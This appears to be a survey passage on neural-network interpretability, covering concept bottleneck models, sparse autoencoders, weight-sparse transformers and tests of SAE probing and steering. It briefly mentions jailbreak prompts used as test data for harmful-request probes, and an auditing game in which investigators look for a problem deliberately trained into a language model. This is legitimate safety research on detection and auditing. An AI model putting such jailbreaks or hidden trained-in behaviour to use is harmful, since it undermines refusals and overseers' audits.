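FaCT finds its concepts without human labels, whereas the designer of a concept bottleneck model (CBM) chooses the concepts beforehand. As *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes, one part of a CBM predicts the concepts from the input, and a second part predicts the label from those concepts. If the second part is linear, each concept's contribution is its predicted value times a weight, and the contributions plus any offset add up exactly to the class score.

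However, the predicted value of a concept can contain information about other properties. Suppose a CBM has to distinguish buses from cars, and every picture shows wheels. The true value of "wheel" is always 1, so it can't separate the two. But if the first part of the model outputs 0.9 for buses and 0.7 for cars, the second part can compute 10 × wheel − 8, which gives 1 for a bus and −1 for a car. The model then classifies every picture correctly. For a bus, the explanation shows that "wheel" contributed 9, which is exactly what the model computed. But the model distinguished the bus from a car through some other property, perhaps the size of its windows, that affected the value called "wheel".

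Information leakage occurs when a model's predicted concepts carry information beyond the concepts themselves. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example in which a model stores the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" and uses it to predict "male". Leakage doesn't lower accuracy, so it is easy to miss. The paper's test for leakage compares how well the predicted concepts and the true concepts predict the label, starting with the concepts least related to the label. If the predicted concepts do better, they contain extra information.

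Rounding each concept to 0 or 1 would remove the leak in the bus example, because 0.9 and 0.7 both become 1. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes models that do this. But *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that some leakage remains even with binary concepts. For example, a model could set "yellow" to 1 for every bus, whatever its colour.

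Designs that represent a concept with a whole vector have more room for extra information. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured how much more the predicted concepts reveal about the label than the true ones do. It found 0.052 for a standard CBM and 0.098 for a concept embedding model, which uses vectors. A design called ECBM scored only 0.002 because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts, so its low score is not evidence that its explanations are good. Each model was trained only once for this comparison, so small differences may not be reliable.

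CBMs also need training data with concept labels, so they are easiest to build for specialised collections such as bird pictures. CBMs can lose accuracy when the task depends on something outside their concept list, as *Concept frustration* (2026) points out. Some designs avoid this by adding a path from the input to the label that bypasses the concepts. According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), such models can become much less accurate when they have to rely on the concepts alone. Like the reconstruction error of an ordinary SAE, the bypass affects the output without belonging to any concept.

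### Adding chosen concepts to an existing network

*Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains a network without changing its weights. It has two kinds of latents, called tokens. Concept tokens represent properties the user picks, such as a beard, and free tokens represent whatever else is in the activation. For each picture, a vision-language model labels whether a concept is present and a segmentation model marks where it is. The concept tokens learn to predict both from the activation. A decoder then learns to rebuild the activation from the concept tokens, and finally the free tokens learn to rebuild what is left.

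Neither the contributions to the output nor the reconstruction is exact. Ding and colleagues call the representation "fully invertible", but they train it only to make the squared error small. They also describe the concept tokens and free tokens as orthogonal, although none of their training terms requires this. The order of training does make the free tokens less likely to repeat what the concept tokens already represent.

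The location labels helped. On photographs of faces, the concept tokens should rebuild the face better than the background. At three layers of a ResNet-18, the error was 1.40 to 1.47 times as large for the background as for the face. The ratio for a concept embedding model was about 1. Ding and colleagues left out deeper layers, where the activations no longer keep clear locations.

The largest networks in these experiments were a ResNet-18 and a mid-sized vision transformer, both tested on ImageNet. The main drawback is that two other models have to label every concept, and their mistakes become part of the explanation. Predicting "beard" accurately also shows only that the activation contains information about beards, which the network's later layers may not use.

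### Replacing a layer with many linear maps

For language models, some researchers replace a single layer instead of the whole network. Transcoders do this with a few active latents, each of which adds a fixed direction to the output. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, argue that this is too restrictive to imitate the original layer well. Their Mixture of Decoders uses experts, each of which is a full linear map:

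output = a₁W₁u + a₂W₂u + …

The vector u contains the layer's hidden units, most of which are active, but only a few of the coefficients a₁, a₂ and so on are nonzero. All experts share one matrix D to keep the number of parameters manageable. Expert n computes Du and then multiplies each entry by the corresponding number in its own list cₙ.

The contributions of the active experts add up exactly to the replacement layer's output, apart from any offset. But the replacement layer only approximates the original, and an expert's contribution is harder to interpret than a latent's because its direction can change with the input. Suppose an expert has the coefficient 2 and the list (1, 0.5). It contributes (6, 1) when Du is (3, 1), but (0, 4) when Du is (0, 4). A label for the expert describes when it is active, but what it adds also depends on hidden units that nobody has interpreted.

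Oldfield and colleagues tested the method on four language models, the largest being Llama-3.2-3B, where each replacement layer had about 86,000 experts. For the same number of active units, the models predicted text better with these layers than with transcoders. Single experts also did about as well as transcoder latents at detecting known topics and steering generated text. These tests measure whether experts specialise, but they can't show that a person who knows the active experts could work out the layer's output.

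One expert tended to be active on every token and apply a transformation common to all of them, much like FaCT's always-active latents. The researchers could train layers without such an expert, but these performed slightly worse. The method also needs extra computation to choose the experts for each token.

### Training with few connections

Another way to avoid a separate dictionary is to make the network simpler. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) trained language models in which most weights are exactly zero, so each unit has few connections. For each of several simple tasks, the researchers then looked for the smallest set of units and connections, called a circuit, that could perform the task without the rest of the model. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text about equally well. Removing a circuit's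 units from the full model severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

A circuit consists of weights that the model uses, so it has no reconstruction error. It is still an approximation of the full model, because researchers keep only enough connections to reach a chosen level of accuracy. They can make the circuit as accurate as they like by adding connections, but this makes it harder to read. People still have to work out what each unit represents.

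*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) goes further and tries to explain single weights. It reports success for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights, far more than in ordinary models. The paper also correctly counts the zeros as interpretable, but most weights are zero by design, so the overall share is less impressive. The sparse models in these tests were a transformer for computer code and one for simple stories, and the evidence doesn't yet extend to large general-purpose models.

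Like FaCT, the method explains a network trained for the purpose. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* proposes connecting such a network to an existing one with "bridges", linear maps that convert activations between the two models. The researchers train the sparse model and the bridges together so that text prediction still works when some layers come from one model and some from the other. An analyst could then change activations in the sparse model, use a bridge to make the corresponding change in the existing model, and check whether that model responds as expected from the circuit.

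## Do the explanations help with practical tasks?

Researchers can test an explanation by using it for a practical task, since they have no list of the network's true concepts to check it against. For example, a correct explanation of how a language model recognises harmful requests should help people detect such requests or change how the model responds. Success is only indirect evidence that the explanation is faithful, though, because a latent can predict an output without affecting it.

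Failure on a practical task is also ambiguous, because a faithful explanation can be less useful than a simpler method. Asking a language model to write about baseball is easier than finding and strengthening a "baseball" latent, even if the latent is correct. Comparisons with methods that read or edit the same activations are more informative, since those methods start from the same information as the SAE.

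### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared how well SAEs and simpler methods detect a concept in a text and steer a language model to write about it. They used two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and took 500 concepts per layer from the published labels of the Gemma Scope SAEs. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 training texts that contained it, and the Gemma model supplied 72 ordinary responses that didn't. The detection test also included texts that used a related word in a different sense.

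The detection score is the AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept gets a higher score than a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5. For steering, the model answered ordinary instructions while the researchers edited its activations. A language model then rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

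score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while a single rating of 0 makes the whole score 0. Averaged over the four layers, the results were:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
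| SAE, latent chosen with the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

LoRA trains small additions to the model's weights, and ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method, learns one direction for both detection and steering. Using the training texts to choose the latent made SAEs much better at detection but didn't improve steering. The detection result suggests that the published labels were often a poor guide to which latent detects a concept.

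The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAEs, which shows the same split more clearly. Suppose that a concept moves the activation along (1, 0), and an unrelated property moves it along (1, 1). The best detector is the direction (1, −1), because the unrelated property doesn't affect it. But adding (1, −1) to an activation adds two units of the concept and removes one unit of the unrelated property. The best direction for detecting a concept can therefore have side effects when used for steering.

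These results are stronger evidence against the labels than against the dictionaries. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic labels often describe single tokens rather than broader ideas, and that this accounts for part of the SAEs' poor performance. The detection task was also fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914. In steering, prompting beat the SAE on 94.5% of the concepts, but the difference in means beat the SAE on only 58.7%, with ties counting as half. The large gap is therefore between editing activations along a fixed direction and prompting a model trained to follow instructions.

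### Probing with little or unreliable data

An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so they can't contain more information about a concept than the activation does. With plenty of clean data, a probe on the activation should therefore do at least as well as a probe on the latents. SAEs might still help when data are scarce or misleading, because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful latents has fewer ways to learn something irrelevant.

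*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or a headline appeared on the front page. The main experiments used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. For the SAE probes, the researchers picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two answers, then fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared these probes with five standard classifiers applied directly to the activations, from logistic regression to small neural networks.

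The researchers asked whether someone who already has the five classifiers would gain from adding SAE probes. For each task, they chose the method with the best score on validation data and reported its score on separate test data. This prevents the common mistake of trying many SAEs and reporting whichever does best on the test. With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced answers, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly.

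Harder conditions gave similar results. The researchers reduced the training data to as few as two examples and varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, but adding SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any setting. An SAE probe also did no better than logistic regression when up to half of the training labels were wrong. On eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language, SAE probes often generalised worse.

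Reading the labels helped in some of those cases. A language model ranked eight latents by how relevant their labels were to the task. Keeping only the most relevant one raised the AUROC on the altered texts by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another. In a third task, the probe seemed to need all eight latents.

*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, an informal account of the same project, reports that SAEs repeatedly showed an early advantage that disappeared once the researchers found a strong baseline. The researchers had hoped that SAEs would perform better, so a bias against SAEs is less likely.

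### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a similar test on a task that matters for safety. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to recognise prompts in which the user wants help with something harmful. Some prompts included jailbreaks, which are instructions designed to get around a model's refusals. Others quoted harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as its word count. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with kinds of jailbreaks and innocent requests that the training data didn't contain.

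An ordinary linear probe on the activations had an AUROC of 0.999 on these unfamiliar prompts. The best single SAE latent couldn't fit the training data well. Probes with about 20 latents fit it well and also worked on new prompts of the same kinds, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

Some of the loss came from the SAE's reconstruction error. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation scored only 0.002 lower on familiar kinds of prompt, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. The error therefore contained information about harmful intent that helped the probe generalise. Further training on chat data reduced the drop on unfamiliar prompts only to 0.039.

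Smith and colleagues offer several explanations for the remaining gap. The SAE may have failed to learn the relevant concepts, or its latents may represent misleading cues just as well as the real ones. The language model may also have no simple concept of harmful intent, in which case even a perfect SAE would not have a latent for it. This test and other groups' negative results led the team to give SAE research a lower priority. The team concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability and that the field had probably invested too much in them, though it didn't call them useless.

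Sam Marks, one of the researchers behind sparse feature circuits, objected that the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, not how well an SAE decomposes activations. He expects that even a complete SAE with a clear meaning for every latent might not make sparse probes generalise better. A fairer test would let a person read the labels and decide which latents the classifier may use. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, and that such a wide gap suggests the SAE didn't find the right concept, whatever the reason.

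Another reader, commenting on the same post as Marks, suggested that the model's concept of harm might differ slightly from the dataset's. A latent that faithfully matched the model's concept would then do worse on the dataset than a probe trained on the dataset's labels. The reader proposed predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse. This would test faithfulness better, because the correct answers would come from the network rather than from human labels.

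### Steering with better labels

A direct reply to *AxBench* came in May 2026. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, kept the Gemma Scope SAEs but replaced their labels. They used posts from 11 forums on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag each post with its topics. For each latent, they computed the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, and predicted that the post had a given tag if this share exceeded a threshold. They scored each pairing of latent and tag with a variant of F₁:

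2TP / (2TP + w·FP + FN)

TP is the number of correctly predicted tags, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. The weight w depends on how common the tag is. For a tag on 1% of the posts, their settings make a false alarm count about ten times as much as a miss, so a latent has to be quite specific to score well. They dropped rare tags and latents that seemed to have little influence on the output, then kept the 50 best pairs for each forum.

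To steer Gemma-2-9B, they set the chosen latent to a fixed value on every token and added the original reconstruction error back. With the "alcohol" latent, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly, which scored 1.5. With the "China" latent, it answered a question about sights in Montgomery, Alabama with a guide to Beijing, which scored 0 because it included the concept but ignored the instruction.

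On several forums, the SAE latents steered about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, although prompting was still better. A random sample of latents with their published labels performed about as poorly as Wu and colleagues had reported. Jørgensen and Hansen chose a separate steering strength for each latent and write that *AxBench* used one strength for all. But Wu and colleagues state that they also chose a separate strength for each concept, so choosing strengths separately doesn't explain the better result.

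The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks, because the LoRA scores come from the original *AxBench* concepts. Prompting also did better on the Stack Exchange topics, probably because they are simpler, and LoRA might have too. But simpler topics don't explain all of the SAE latents' gain. On the rating for including the concept, the latents nearly matched prompting on the same topics, which they hadn't done with the published labels. The new labels therefore seem to describe what the latents do to the output more accurately.

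The two studies also tested different things. Wu and colleagues started with a concept and needed a latent that could produce it, as a user with a particular aim would. Jørgensen and Hansen started with more than 130,000 latents per layer and kept those that matched some tag especially well. Their result shows that some latents have the effect their labels suggest, but not that the average latent does, or that a suitable latent exists for a concept chosen in advance. This may be why choosing latents with labelled examples helped in Jørgensen and Hansen's study but not in *AxBench*.

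The latents still steered well when Jørgensen and Hansen selected them only by how well they matched the tags, without first checking their influence on the output. So a label based on when a latent is active was a good guide to what the latent causes, at least for these topics. The result may not apply to other models, since the researchers didn't manage to steer Llama-3.1-8B well with its published SAEs. The ratings also had errors. For example, the judge gave a "Spain" latent 0 for including the concept when it made the model write a code comment in Spanish.

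### Suppressing a concept

In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) used Gemma-2-2B, DeepSeek-R1 and five datasets to compare SAE latents with a model's own neurons for removing a concept, the reverse of steering towards it. They first measured how much a unit's activity differs between concepts, using a score based on the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and largest when they don't overlap. SAE latents separated the concepts better than neurons did.

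The researchers then either switched units off or only reduced their activity. When they only reduced activity, SAEs allowed more precise control than neurons. This makes sense if a unit serves several concepts, because switching it off damages all of them.

Their own method, Attenuation via Posterior Probabilities, uses the distribution of a unit's activity for each concept to target the suppression. Suppose a latent's activity is near 2 in 30% of the texts about wheels and in 10% of an equal number of other texts. When its activity is near 2, the probability that the text is about wheels is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 75%. The method removed concepts effectively with the smallest increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

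These findings don't contradict *AxBench*, because they compare SAEs with neurons rather than with prompting, finetuning or a difference in means. They support the original reason for using SAEs, that single neurons mix too many concepts. But SAEs may not be the best way to remove a concept. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* cites a study in which setting related SAE latents to fixed values was less effective than other methods at removing knowledge about bioweapons from a model.

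### Finding concepts nobody specified

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the negative results come from tasks where the concept is known beforehand, namely probing, steering and unlearning. Many other methods can use labelled examples of a known concept. SAEs should be more useful for finding out which concepts matter, because they supply a long list of candidates.

An earlier study led by Movva looked for properties of news headlines that predict how many readers click on them. The researchers trained an SAE on embeddings (vectors that each summarise a headline) and selected the latents that best predicted clicks. A language model then turned each one into a hypothesis, such as that headlines about a certain topic attract more readers. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than several alternatives, including asking a language model directly,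 and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

Peng and colleagues point out that an unreliable latent does less harm here than in steering. Once researchers have a hypothesis, they can test it without the SAE by labeling the headlines directly. This check catches false hypotheses, but it can't reveal concepts that the SAE missed. A confirmed hypothesis describes headlines and readers, and it would still be true if the network that produced the embeddings made no use of the concept. This success therefore provides little evidence that the explanations are faithful to the network.

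Their other main example does concern a network's computation. A language model wrote the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and then rhymed it with "rabbit". In a sparse dictionary, a close relative of an SAE, latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active before the second line began. This suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, a hypothesis that few people would have thought to test. The researchers confirmed it by intervening on the model.

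Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between known and unknown concepts isn't absolute. They cite some positive results for known concepts, and Jørgensen and Hansen's latents are a later example. Someone who mainly wants to monitor or control a model may care more about known concepts, and would then have less reason to use SAEs.

### Debugging and audits

AI developers have used SAEs for discovery in their own safety work. Smith and colleagues found that one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have learned to detect punctuation instead of harm. The researchers removed this and similar differences before comparing the methods. Removing them probably made the linear probe look better too, since it could otherwise have learned the same shortcuts.

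They doubt they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone, but *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simpler baselines without SAEs were about as good at exposing misleading cues and faulty data. One such baseline, as Smith and colleagues describe it, is to look at the texts that an ordinary probe scores highest.

The same thing happened in an auditing game, an exercise in which investigators look for a problem that others have deliberately trained into a language model. SAEs had seemed especially useful there, but Marks reports that semantic search, which finds training texts by their meaning, was a good alternative. He concludes that investigators can learn more from the training data than he had expected, so fewer tasks require interpretability methods of any kind.

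Marks sees more promise in cases where nobody has data that isolate the unwanted behaviour. In their work on sparse feature circuits, he and his colleagues had a classifier that predicted people's professions partly from their gender. They removed the latents whose labels referred to gender, without using any examples labelled by gender. Someone later found that deleting gendered words from the texts also worked well. Marks says this makes him less confident that the method would work on harder problems, where there may be no obvious words to delete.
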